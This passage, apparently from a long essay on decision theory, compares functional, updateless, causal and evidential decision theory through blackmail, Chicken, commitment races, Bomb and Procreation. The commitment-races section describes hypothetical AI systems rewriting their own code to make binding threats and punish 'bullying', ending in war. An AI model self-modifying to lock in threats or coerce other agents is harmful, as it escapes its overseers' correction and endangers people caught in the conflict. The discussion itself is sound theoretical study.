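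### Dai's later doubts

Dai himself has become much less confident in UDT. In his later post he wrote that he was "really not sure" whether it was on the right track, and listed problems that had emerged since he proposed it. One concerns what he calls indexical values, which depend on who or where the agent is. For example, someone who wants money for herself might not care whether a copy of her gets it. Before the copying she may want both future copies to do well, but afterwards each copy wants the money for itself. UDT avoids this conflict by scoring complete histories of the world, in which nothing marks one of the copies as "me". But people do seem to have indexical values, and UDT provides no guidance on what to do about them.

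He also asks how people could use the theory. Dai's agent can read her own program and work out which other programs must agree with it, but people have no such access.

Another of his puzzles uses the argument from riches against UDT. In a large population, 90% of people follow UDT and the rest follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. They meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example. Followers of UDT cooperate, because if they all defected, each would get only 1. They average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Followers of CDT defect and average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

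Followers of CDT keep their advantage even when followers of UDT are a small minority, because they still defect against that minority. A defender of UDT can say that followers of CDT profit only because others mistake them for twins, and that anyone can do well by cheating undetected. But in a population like this, a follower of CDT who wants only her own winnings has no reason to change her theory.

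## Refusing to pay a blackmailer who predicts you

An updateless agent pays the mugger because a policy of paying was a good bet before the coin landed. The same reasoning leads her to refuse to pay a blackmailer, because people who pay attract blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with mechanical blackmail, a case that Soares and Fallenstein published in 2015.

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and his victim. He has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once he starts the program, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim within 24 hours can stop it. He wants the money but not the scandal, so he starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay, and he predicts perfectly. When the program starts, it sends the victim a letter explaining all this. Should she pay?

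CDT recommends paying, because the program is already running and $1,000 will stop it from costing her $1,000,000. EDT also recommends paying, because the news that she had paid would be $999,000 better than the news that she had refused. CDT recommended refusing in XOR blackmail because paying could not remove any termites, but here paying prevents the loss. Of the three theories, only FDT recommends refusing.

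Fiona treats the letter as she treated the sight of the full box. If her function outputs "pay", the blackmailer foresees it, starts the program and collects $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", he foresees that and never starts the program, so she loses nothing. She therefore refuses. Followers of CDT and EDT can also see the advantage of being someone who refuses, and before the blackmailer makes his forecast, they would pay up to $1,000 for a device that bound them to do so.

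If the blackmailer's predictions are always correct, Fiona never receives a letter, so her policy of refusing to pay never harms her. The policy is harder to defend if he is sometimes wrong.

### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

Let e be the probability that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer and starts the program. Suppose for simplicity that he always recognises payers. Then:

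Expected loss from paying = $1,000

Expected loss from refusing = $1,000,000e

Refusing is the better policy only if e is below 0.1%. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the error rate is 0.09%, so refusing costs $900 on average, and Fiona refuses even after she receives the letter. They add that she would pay at 0.011%, but this is a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110. Their point would hold at 0.11%, where refusing costs $1,100.

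If 0.09% of refusers receive a letter, nine out of 10,000 lose $1,000,000 each, for a total of $9 million. If all 10,000 were payers, they would lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. The policy of refusing saves $1,000 for each of the 9,991 people who never receive a letter, but each of the nine who do could have saved $999,000 by paying.

The limit depends on the size of the demand. If the blackmailer asks for D dollars and threatens damage of L, FDT recommends refusing only while e is below D/L. For a demand of $500,000 the limit is one half, and for a demand of $1 it is one in a million. Fiona therefore gives in to small demands unless the blackmailer almost never blackmails people who would refuse.

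Real victims would also be unsure what kind of blackmailer they face. Suppose Fiona's prior gives a 0.2% chance that her blackmailer threatens everyone and a 99.8% chance that he is a perfect predictor. Refusing then costs her $2,000 on average, so she pays the $1,000. FDT's advice to defy blackmailers therefore applies to fewer cases than the original story might suggest.

### Ruin for the sake of a dollar

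Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* objects to FDT with the case of someone who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it came out. She can prevent this by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. He is extremely reliable at predicting how people will react, but not infallible, so a follower of FDT could find herself in this position. She is certain that nothing like it will ever happen to her again, so refusing would not deter anybody. FDT tells her to refuse because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay, because she is already being blackmailed and refusing can't change that.

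A commenter on his post objected in 2022 that FDT would recommend paying such a small sum if the blackmailer were fallible enough. Schwarz agreed, but replied that FDT still recommends accepting ruin if the blackmailer is reliable enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only when the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz's victim is therefore very rare, but a theory of rational choice should still recommend the right action in her case.

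Parfit told a similar story in 1984, about two men on a desert island. One has a bomb and has made himself someone who always carries out his threats. He uses the bomb to enslave the other, who wins his freedom by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. One day the bomb's owner forgets this and demands a coconut. The other man refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit thought the second man had been rational to make himself ignore threats, but was irrational to ignore this one.

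Defenders of FDT reply that blackmailers seldom threaten agents who refuse to pay, so one should count the many refusers who are left alone as well as the few who are ruined. As with the transparent boxes, the two sides measure success differently. Schwarz compares results within each decision problem, however it came about. CDT does better by that test because the victim pays a dollar and avoids ruin. He admits that he cannot prove his test is the right one.

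The reply also assumes that the blackmailer can distinguish refusers from payers and cares about the difference. In mechanical blackmail he cares because the program would ruin him too. If the victim pays with probability p, starting the program is worth 1,000p − 1,000,000(1 − p) to him, which is positive only when p is above about 0.999. A blackmailer who loses nothing when a victim refuses has no such reason to be selective and might as well write to everyone. Refusing then gives no protection, and FDT recommends paying.

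Another reply, which a reader passed on to Schwarz, is that the victim may not be real. The blackmailer has to predict how she would react to a letter, so the person deciding whether to pay might be only the hypothetical victim in his forecast. Her refusal would then spare the real one. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. Even if the person deciding took the idea literally and cared only about the real victim, under CDT refusing is better only if she is more than 99.9999% sure that she is hypothetical, because refusing saves $1 if she is hypothetical but costs $999,999 if she is real.

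### When the blackmailer is updateless too

So far the blackmailer has adjusted his behaviour to what he expects of the victim. But he can reason as she does. If he were the sort of person who threatens everyone, whatever they would do, then a victim who foresaw this would pay. Using the payoffs from mechanical blackmail, their policies combine as follows:

| | Victim would pay | Victim would refuse |
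|---|---|---|
| He threatens only predicted payers | He gains $1,000, she loses $1,000 | No threat, and nobody loses anything |
| He threatens everyone | He gains $1,000, she loses $1,000 | Each loses $1,000,000 |

If the blackmailer threatens only people who would pay, his target's best policy is to refuse, and if she refuses, his best policy is to threaten only those who would pay. If he threatens everyone, her best policy is to pay, and if she pays, he has no reason to change his policy. Both combinations are therefore stable, and being updateless is not enough for either of them to know which to expect.

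The blackmailer leaves Fiona alone if he predicts her policy and chooses his in response, but she pays if she is the one who predicts and responds. The original story favors Fiona because it stipulates that he looks at her policy and adapts. If neither takes the other's policy into account, he may threaten everyone while she refuses everyone, and each then loses $1,000,000.

### Two drivers who both commit

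The game of Chicken shows how two agents could reach that outcome even though each chose the best policy by her own prior. Suppose that one driver's utilities for daring and swerving are as follows, and that the other's are symmetric:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Dare | 1 | −10 |

A driver with a flexible policy swerves if the other driver is going to dare, and otherwise dares. A driver with a firm policy always dares. Suppose that with probability q the second driver is a responder, who works out the first driver's policy and makes the best reply to it. Otherwise the second driver is firm.

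A responder who meets a flexible driver dares, because he knows that she will then swerve. She also swerves for a firm driver, so the flexible policy is worth −1 whatever q is. The firm policy gets 1 against a responder, who swerves, and −10 against another firm driver:

U(firm) = q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

The firm policy is better if q is above 9/11, or about 82%. If she thinks that 95% of drivers are responders, the firm policy is worth 0.45 to her and the flexible one is worth −1, so she commits to daring. But if the other driver has the same prior and reasons the same way, he commits too, and they crash and get −10 each.

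If an updateless driver sees at the last moment that the other driver has thrown his steering wheel out of the window, she still drives straight and crashes. Her policy already covers that observation, and she adopted it because, by her prior, making responders swerve was worth the risk of a crash. A follower of CDT who had not committed herself in advance would swerve and lose only 1.

If the drivers knew they were twins, FDT would have them both swerve, since a payoff of 0 is better than −10. The danger is greatest for agents who reason alike but don't know it, or who each expect the other to respond.

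### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this kind of situation could push agents to commit as early as possible. He was writing about "consequentialists", meaning agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care whether malicious behaviour in the past created their present options. Such agents threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation is at stake. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

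An agent loses the race to commit first if she learns of the other's commitment, or works it out by reasoning, before she has made her own, regardless of who commits earlier in time. This gives her a reason to commit before she has thought very much. Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more about the world and one another before committing, but each gains by committing sooner.

Commitments meant to prevent bullying can also lead to disaster. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet years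 later, this difference leads to war.

Reasonable agents could disagree like this. Suppose, for example, that a joint project can give either of two agents up to 100 units. The second can have his full 100 as long as the first takes no more than 50, but each unit she takes beyond 50 reduces the most he can get by 2. The Nash solution gives her 50 and him 100, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 67 each. If she insists on 67 and he insists on 100, no division satisfies them both.

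Kokotajlo considered the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replied that an AI system could make a binding commitment just by altering its own code, which would make its threats easier to believe, and that it might have less reason than people do to fear retaliation or worry about its reputation. He was not sure the problem is big, but he said he had once resolved to be updateless from then on and was now glad he had been unable to bind himself.

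### Would capable agents coordinate?

Soto's 2024 essay on updatelessness disputes the claim, sometimes used to dismiss these worries, that very intelligent agents will be updateless and will therefore coordinate. An agent who lets her choice depend on what she learns about another agent can adapt to him, but he can exploit this by giving her something to adapt to. If she ignores what she learns about him, he cannot steer her in this way, but she is stuck with any mistakes in her prior.

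She cannot escape this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. He can exploit that decision if it depends on what she has learned, and otherwise she is following her prior. She can also learn what he will probably do just by thinking about the game. Soto imagines an agent who notices this after a few seconds and commits to being aggressive before learning anything more.

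Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they use it only in ways their earlier selves would have approved of. Soto agreed, but said it is hard to decide what the earlier self should approve. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and some of their decisions lead to a crash. He saw a less than even chance that most superintelligent agents would coordinate easily, but thought practical rules of thumb might solve much of the problem.

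Yudkowsky expects capable agents to avoid commitment races by making bullying unprofitable. Suppose two agents must divide $10 and get nothing if they disagree. He considers $5 each fair. If the other agent demands $6, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help the other agent, because the probability of acceptance stays the same. Yudkowsky himself would get about $3.33 on average, less than the $4 he would get by always giving in.

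The same idea would make Chicken much safer. A driver who meets a firm opponent could dare slightly more than one time in eleven and otherwise swerve. The firm driver would then average slightly less than the 0 he would have got if both had swerved. She would lose about 1.82 on average, which is more than the 1 she loses by always swerving but much less than the 10 she loses in a crash. Disagreements about fairness would also do less damage. In the joint project, the first agent could accept the second's demand for 100 slightly less than two thirds of the time, so they would usually reach a deal.

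An agent with an optimistic prior might still prefer to be firm. If she thinks that 95% of drivers are responders, being firm is worth 0.45 to her and the partial defence about −0.09. The partial defence gains her nothing against responders, who swerve when she does, and she loses against firm drivers. Firmness stops being attractive only if she expects enough of the other drivers to be firm or to defend themselves in the same way. Soto doubted that all superintelligent agents would expect this, or would agree on what is fair. An agent might even punish others for having a different standard of fairness.

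Kokotajlo thought that agents who deserved to be called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he was not confident that the AI systems people build would do so. Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he did not know how to solve, and said he had only been describing what a solution would have to achieve.

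## Two cases against functional decision theory: Bomb and Procreation

FDT's advice is easiest to accept when nobody ever has to act on it. A perfect predictor never blackmails Fiona, for example, so her policy of refusing to pay never harms her. Two critics, William MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz, have described cases in which followers of FDT do have to act on its advice. MacAskill's agent dies as a result, and Schwarz's ends up miserable.

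### A bomb in the free box

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* includes a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to see which box she would choose. If the simulation took Right, he put a bomb in Left. If it took Left, he put nothing there.

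The predictor goes wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. He has left a note saying he predicted that she would take Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. She has a happy life, but she is the only person left in the universe. She knows that nobody will ever predict her actions again, so her choice cannot affect her reputation or any later prediction.

CDT and EDT both tell her to pay the $100, because she can see the bomb. FDT tells her to take Left. It compares the two policies she might have for the moment when she sees a bomb:

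| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Would take Left on seeing a bomb | No bomb, she loses nothing | Bomb, she burns to death |
| Would take Right on seeing a bomb | Bomb, she pays $100 | No bomb, she loses nothing |

Let e be the predictor's error rate and D the sum of money that would be as bad for her to lose as her life. Then:

Expected loss from the policy of taking Left = D × e

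Expected loss from the policy of taking Right = $100 × (1 − e)

If e is one in a trillion trillion (10⁻²⁴), taking Left is the better policy unless D is above about $10²⁶. If she values her life at $10 million, a policy of taking Left costs her far less than a trillionth of a cent on average, while a policy of taking Right costs almost the full $100. The risk of death from the Left policy is also much smaller than the risk people accept when they drive across town to save $100.

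Bomb depends on the predictor's tiny error rate. If the predictor never made mistakes, an agent who would take Left could never find a bomb there, and the scenario would be impossible.

### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring her should choose the act that brings the most. Expected utility is a way of dealing with uncertainty, so when there is none, she only has to compare the outcomes. He thinks any plausible decision theory must then recommend the act with the best outcome.

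One-boxing in the standard Newcomb problem doesn't violate the principle, because the chooser doesn't know what is in the opaque box. Leaving the $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent does violate it, and so does paying the driver after reaching the city or paying the mugger after the coin lands tails. The principle therefore rules out FDT and UDT but allows CDT and EDT.

MacAskill holds that an agent gives a probability of one to anything that is part of her evidence. This is his reply to the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything about the physical world. He adds that a similar principle for near-certainty would support his argument just as well. This seems right, since a small doubt about whether the object in the box is a bomb would hardly make taking the box sensible.

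The blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived the case in June 2026, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, objecting more bluntly that under FDT, people should set themselves on fire for no benefit. Defenders called this wording unfair, because an agent is better off if her algorithm is disposed to take Left. He replied that when she acts, she knows that no benefit will follow.

### What did the simulation see?

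The calculation above assumes that the simulation saw a bomb and a note, as the agent does. A commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that the story does not specify this. If the simulation instead saw an empty Left box, it would have taken that box, since it was free, and the predictor would have put no bomb there. The agent then sees a bomb only because the predictor made a mistake, and his forecast did not depend on how she responds to it. In this version, UDT also recommends taking Right.

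If the simulation did see a bomb, she cannot tell from what she sees whether she is the simulation or the real person. The commenter thought that the objection then succeeds against UDT, at least for an agent who cares only about herself. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right. UDT cannot recommend Right, because it scores whole histories of the world and so requires her to care about the real person even if she is the simulation. Another reader objected that, before she opened her eyes, even a selfish agent would have wanted to bind herself to take Left. The commenter accepted this but could not see why she should take Left if she had not bound herself.

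Bentham's Bulldog denies that the agent has any reason to wonder whether she is the simulation, because we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious and she knows that she is conscious. This stipulation is risky for a critic, because if she can tell from something in her own experience that she is not the simulation, the same thing might lead her to choose differently from it, and then it is hard to see why the predictor should be so accurate.

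### Judging the bet after losing it

In his replies to MacAskill, Abram Demski accepted that FDT recommends Left but denied that this advice is bizarre. The problem's description implies that the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who would take Left does better than one who would take Right. He compared someone who points to the rare agent who takes Left and loses to a gambler who makes an excellent bet, loses, and complains that the bet now looks irrational.

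He also noted that the two sides disagree about what the decision problem is. Suppose a story included the bomb and the $100 but not the predictor. CDT and EDT would treat it as the same problem as Bomb, because the agent's options and their results are the same. FDT would treat it as a different problem and recommend Right.

Demski made the difference precise with game trees, which begin before anything has happened and branch at each chance event and each choice. In Bomb, the best strategy for the whole tree is to take Left on seeing a bomb. CDT also requires subgame optimality, meaning that the strategy must be the best one from every later point onward, including points the agent was very unlikely to reach. UDT drops that requirement. Demski also suggested that this gives a clear meaning to the claim that UDT gets the most utility: it has the highest expected utility by the prior that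 defines the problem. MacAskill found it striking that the paper on FDT never mentions this standard, and he did not find the standard compelling.

Defenders have also attacked Guaranteed Payoffs directly, because agents who follow it cannot profit from some ordinary-looking bets. Suppose a reliable predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, putting up $2 against her $1. Whoever loses can back out, and nothing that happens will affect the rest of her life. If the predictor loses, it pays only if it predicted that she would pay after losing. She calls heads and the coin lands tails. She now knows that paying would cost her $1 and gain her nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should back out. But the predictor foresees this in anyone who follows the principle, and never pays them. People who would pay gain 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average, while people who would back out gain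 nothing.

This is the counterfactual mugging with smaller stakes, except that the agent agreed to the bet before the toss. The agreement makes paying seem much more natural, but it also gives a causal theorist more ways to respond. He can advise her to bind herself before the toss, or point out that most people dislike breaking their word. If she did not bind herself and cares only about money, he has to say that she should keep the dollar, and he would probably accept that conclusion.

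### What is left of the objection

The comparison with a gambler is not quite fair to MacAskill, because a gambler who has lost cannot recover his stake, while the agent in Bomb can still avoid losing hers. A passenger may have been right to board a plane and still be right to use a parachute when the engines fail. FDT's defenders will answer that no predictor had forecast whether the passenger would use the parachute, whereas an agent who would take Right on seeing the bomb nearly always sees one and has to pay to avoid it. That is true, but it explains why she would have wanted to be a different sort of agent, which MacAskill never denied.

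It also matters who benefits from the policy. Unlike the hitchhiker who pays, someone who takes the bomb has received nothing from her policy and never will, because the only versions of her who save $100 are those for whom the predictor was right. She is like the person who pays the mugger after tails, except that she loses her life instead of $100. Bomb therefore gives no new reason to doubt FDT to someone who already thinks that one should pay the mugger. But it should worry people who accepted FDT because of the hitchhiker, since they may have been persuaded by the idea of paying for something one has actually received.

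In practice, FDT would almost never recommend taking a box with a bomb in it. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability h to the supposed predictor being a liar who leaves a bomb and the same note for everybody. If she values her life at $10 million, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of about $10 million × h, while the policy of taking Right still costs $100. FDT therefore recommends Right whenever h is above one in 100,000, and most people would put h far higher than that. But MacAskill stipulates that the predictor is genuine, and a theory of rational choice has to answer the question as he asked it. In that case, FDT recommends that the agent die painfully to save $100 that she knows she will not get.

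### Procreation

*On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which FDT's recommendation is harder to defend as a good bet. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he would much rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would probably not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children.

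Schwarz gives no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose the man values not existing at 0, existing with children at 10, and existing without children at 100. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that his father would have had him, perhaps by accident, even if FDT had advised against having children. Under FDT, having children is worth 10 and not having them is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5, so he has them. A follower of CDT in his position already exists and cannot change what his father did, so he compares 100 with 10 and stays childless.

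In most of the cases that favour FDT, followers of CDT can see why one would want to be the sort of person who acts as FDT recommends. A follower of CDT in the desert would pay for a device that forced her to hand over the $1,000. Procreation is different, as Schwarz points out. A boy of ten who expected to face this choice, and who followed CDT or EDT, would want to bind himself to have no children. An engineer who could install a decision theory in him at birth would also choose CDT, because by then the father has already made his choice. An agent who follows FDT evaluates an act by supposing that FDT in general recommends it, so she counts the choices of other people who follow the theory as well as the consequences of her own character.

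A commenter on Schwarz's post doubted that the story is consistent. If the father faced the same choice, he too had reason to think that his father followed FDT, and so on back through the generations. The chain must have begun with someone who had no such reason. That man would have had no children, since they would have made him miserable, so his descendants would not exist. Schwarz replied that he had meant the case to be uncertain throughout. A family could then start by accident, or through an ancestor who followed another theory, and the man needs only a reasonable belief about his father. He also could not see any meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in Procreation.

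There is one such sense, but it depends on whose decision theory one imagines changing. Keep the same figures, and count people who might have existed as well as those who do:

| Average utility of the son | Father follows FDT | Father follows the same theory as his son |
|---|---|---|
| Son follows FDT | 10 | 10 |
| Son follows CDT | 100 | 5 |

The left-hand column shows the case as Schwarz wrote it, and there the follower of CDT is far better off. He exists because his father followed FDT and had a child, which made the father miserable. In the right-hand column, families that follow CDT mostly die out, while those that follow FDT continue, with every generation miserable. But even there, a follower of CDT who does exist is happier than any follower of FDT. Similarly, among people who see a full transparent box, followers of CDT get more money than followers of FDT.

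### Is the case fair?

Defenders of FDT prefer the right-hand column. One of them, Heighn, argued about Procreation with Bentham's Bulldog, posting as omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. Heighn called the case unfair because, by specifying that the father followed FDT, it penalises people for their theory instead of their decisions. omnizoid answered that such people could easily do better by following CDT and having no children. Heighn replied that the man could choose whether to have children but not which decision theory to follow. omnizoid thought this did not matter, because people who took his advice would be happy and those who took Heighn's would be miserable.

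Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claims for FDT to fair problems, which exclude worlds like MacAskill's, where people burn followers of FDT at the stake. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds to which boxes she takes, not why. Bomb is also fair, so FDT's defenders cannot dismiss it on these grounds.

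Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the definition of a fair problem does not work as it stands, and they give a counterexample. Somebody owns a copy of Fiona, and each player presses a red or a green button and loses $100 for matching the copy's choice. Fiona always loses, because she and her copy reason alike, while a follower of CDT might win. Yet the definition counts the game as fair, because the penalty depends only on which button the player presses and not on the theory that led her to press it. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare Fiona's result in this game with a CDT follower's result in a game against a copy of *him*. They do not know a general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

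Procreation has much the same structure, with the father in place of the copy. Once the father has acted, any man who has children gets 10 and any man who does not gets 100, whatever his theory. Followers of FDT do badly here because the father they depend on reasons as they do. The right-hand column of the table gives the matching problem for CDT, so Heighn had a point, although "unfair" may be a misleading word for it. Real people have parents who think like them, and a man in this position still has to decide what to do, even if philosophers exclude his problem when they compare theories.

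Schwarz objects to the definition itself, because its implications change with what it means for an outcome to "depend on" behaviour. If it means that the act is evidence about the outcome, followers of EDT will often do better than followers of FDT. If it means causal influence, a two-boxer can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, since the outcome depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. FDT does better only on a reading of "depends" that its defenders chose to suit it.

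FDT has a narrower defence against some of the games that reward two-boxers. In *Newcomb's Revenge*, a demon pays people who would take two boxes in the original problem, and Bentham's Bulldog uses a similar game against FDT. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that the demon has to deceive its simulation of the player. If a simulated follower of FDT knew that she was in *Revenge*, she would know that two-boxing pays and take both boxes, so she must believe that she is playing the original game. Games with such deception can just as easily favour FDT. In *Newcomb's Apology*, the predictor puts in the million if the agent would one-box in the original problem and then lets her take both boxes, so a follower of FDT gets $1,001,000 and a follower of CDT gets $1,000. No theory does best in all such games, which is a good reason to leave deception out of a comparison. But this defence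 doesn't help with Procreation or Bomb, where nobody need be deceived.

### Can results decide between the theories?

Supporters of FDT often say that it gets more utility, which is a version of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. MacAskill found that Yudkowsky and Soares measure this in several ways in their paper. In some passages they ask how well followers of a theory do over their lives, and in others how well they would do on average if they faced one dilemma repeatedly. Elsewhere they count only fair problems, or include what the agent would have received in other possible worlds. These measures can rank decision theories differently. Over many repetitions of Bomb, people who would take Left lose less than people who would take Right, but among people who see a bomb, those who take Right do far better.

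As with blackmail, each side prefers the measure that agrees with its theory. Bentham's Bulldog makes this complaint in his 2026 post. He argues that FDT may get the most utility that depends on an agent's algorithm, but CDT gets the most utility that the agent's act causes, and EDT gets the most utility that the act leads the agent to expect.

Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory and AI, had argued earlier that there is no agreed way to score decision theories, even on a single problem. He suspected that choosing a measure is just as hard as choosing a theory, because each is fairly easy to translate into the other. For example, someone who thinks that an act's value lies in its effects will score only effects, so CDT will score best.

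Sylvester Kollin, one of the proposers of open-minded updatelessness, applied a similar doubt to the twin prisoner's dilemma. He had no objection to FDT's view of agents as algorithms, but he denied that higher winnings are a reason to adopt it. If they were, they could equally support thinking of an agent as deciding on behalf of her genes, which he meant as an absurd consequence. On his view, each decision theory stipulates what expected value is, so comparing winnings cannot be a neutral test of those stipulations.

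These arguments show that results cannot settle the dispute by themselves, but not that they are irrelevant. Defenders of CDT still have to explain why it doesn't matter that its followers leave Newcomb's problem with less money, and defenders of FDT have to explain why its followers should accept burning to death in Bomb. Clifton and a co-author are more sceptical in a forum post on the idea that rational agents are the ones who win. They think winning offers "very little guidance", because on some readings a very wide range of beliefs and decisions counts as rational.

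*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a forum post from July 2026, suggests that neither side of the renewed argument persuades the other because FDT's supporters and academic decision theorists are working on different questions. It quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that much of the disagreement is about what the project of decision theory is. MacAskill had drawn much the same distinction in 2019, between judging acts and judging the procedures that produce them. The distinction does not completely resolve the disagreement, because people like Heighn hold that an act is wise exactly when one should want to be the sort of agent who does it. For them, the best procedure also settles what the agent in front of the bomb should do.

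### A score for whole populations

To compare theories by their results, we have to decide which people to compare. For example, Bentham's Bulldog claims that followers of EDT do better in the smoking lesion case because they are less likely to smoke and so have better health on average. That could be true if the lesion also made people less likely to adopt EDT, since its followers would then have fewer lesions than other people. But teaching EDT to everybody would not remove any lesions, and would only deprive some people of the pleasure of smoking.

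In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes a measure that captures this difference. He imagines a policy-maker who can make a whole population follow one theory, perhaps through education, and asks which theory would give people the highest average utility. A theory's score is the average utility that would result from imposing it on everyone, not the average among people who already follow it.

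He also proposes a new theory, personal decision theory, under which each agent chooses the act that maximises the utility she herself expects to have if she performs it. He takes CDT to require maximising an average over the population. Suppose smoking would be good for 60% of people and bad for 40%, and a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0. Followers of CDT, as Sjölander understands it, all smoke, because smoking is better on average, and the population's average score is 0.6. Followers of personal decision theory smoke only if it is good for them, and the average score is 1.

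Sjölander proves that, on his measure, CDT does at least as well as EDT, and personal decision theory does at least as well as any theory. He assumes that agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory requires them to maximise, and that the theory affects their utility only through the acts it leads them to choose.

The result for personal decision theory is less surprising than it sounds, because under the first assumption each agent knows exactly how every act would turn out for her, and she can't do better than choose the best one. The theory is also not obviously a rival to CDT. Lewis's version of CDT already uses the agent's own probabilities for how the things *she* cares about depend on what she does, so an agent with perfect knowledge of those facts would make the same choices under either theory. Sjölander suspects that some writers have understood CDT in this personal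 way.

In Newcomb's problem the second assumption may fail, because an agent's theory can affect the prediction as well as her choice. A predictor who studies eye movements or brain activity, for example, might notice what years of following CDT have done to her. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing a two-boxing theory, instead of a one-boxing one, would raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. With $1,000 in the transparent box and a possible $1,000,000 in the other, a two-boxing theory gains $1,000 from the transparent box and loses $1,000,000 × Δ from the opaque one. It therefore scores higher only if

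Δ < 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001

If the predictor relies only on traits such as age, sex and education, which imposing a theory would not change, Δ is zero and two-boxing does better by $1,000. If the predictor stays 99% accurate whatever theory people follow, Δ is 0.98 and one-boxing does better by $979,000. This assumes that the predictor is equally accurate for followers of any two theories that always recommend the same act. Sjölander compares only EDT, CDT and personal decision theory by name, but on that assumption any theory that makes everyone one-box gets the same score as EDT.

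This measure is well defined, and it shows that the ranking can depend on how the predictor works. A two-boxer can accept this and still take both boxes. He agrees that a policy-maker would do well to raise one-boxers if the predictor could detect the difference, but he denies that this settles what a person in front of the boxes should do. The measure also favours FDT in Bomb, although Sjölander does not discuss that case. If a government taught FDT to eight billion people and each of them then faced the two boxes, nearly all of them would save $100, and the chance that anyone would burn is less than one in a hundred trillion. That gives the government an excellent reason to teach FDT, but MacAskill asked what someone should do who can already see the bomb.

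The measure doesn't cover Procreation, because Sjölander assumes that agents act independently, but a son's existence depends on his father's choice. To extend it, one would have to decide whether the policy-maker imposes the theory on the fathers as well as the sons, and how to count sons who would never be born. If she imposes it only on the sons, CDT scores higher. If she includes the fathers and gives each son who is never born a score of zero, FDT scores higher with the figures used earlier. If she includes the fathers but counts only the sons who exist, CDT scores higher again, with a much smaller population.

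## A predictor that relies on statistics instead of simulating the chooser

Sjölander's ranking of one-boxing and two-boxing depends on how the predictor works. The predictor's method also matters in FDT, which recommends one-boxing because the forecast depends on the chooser's decision function. But a predictor who only knows which groups of people tend to one-box has no model of the chooser's reasoning.

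CDT and EDT disagree about such a predictor even if it is not very accurate. At 60% accuracy, as in Nozick's example, EDT recommends one-boxing, which has an expected payoff of $600,000, compared with $401,000 for two-boxing. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, because the agent's choice has no effect on her traits or on what the predictor inferred from them. FDT's recommendation is less clear.

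### Predicting choices from categories

Some philosophers doubt that a Newcomb problem could ever occur. Bermúdez challenged anyone who disagreed to describe one in full, and Neal answers with a predictor who sorts people into categories. In one example, the predictor notes whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four facts give 16 categories, but the facts need not cause anybody's choice. For example, height might be useful only because it is a clue to a person's sex.

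The predictor also has to know how often people in each category take one box. People may not choose as they say they would in a hypothetical case, so he has to convince a sample of them that they are in a real Newcomb problem. He cannot predict anything yet, so he fakes his record, perhaps by bribing people to say that he predicted their choices correctly. If he finds from the sample that he cannot achieve the accuracy he claimed, he claims a lower accuracy to a new sample, who may choose differently because of it. Once he can achieve the accuracy he claims, he can start making real predictions. The scheme would be expensive and dishonest, but it would not require future technology.

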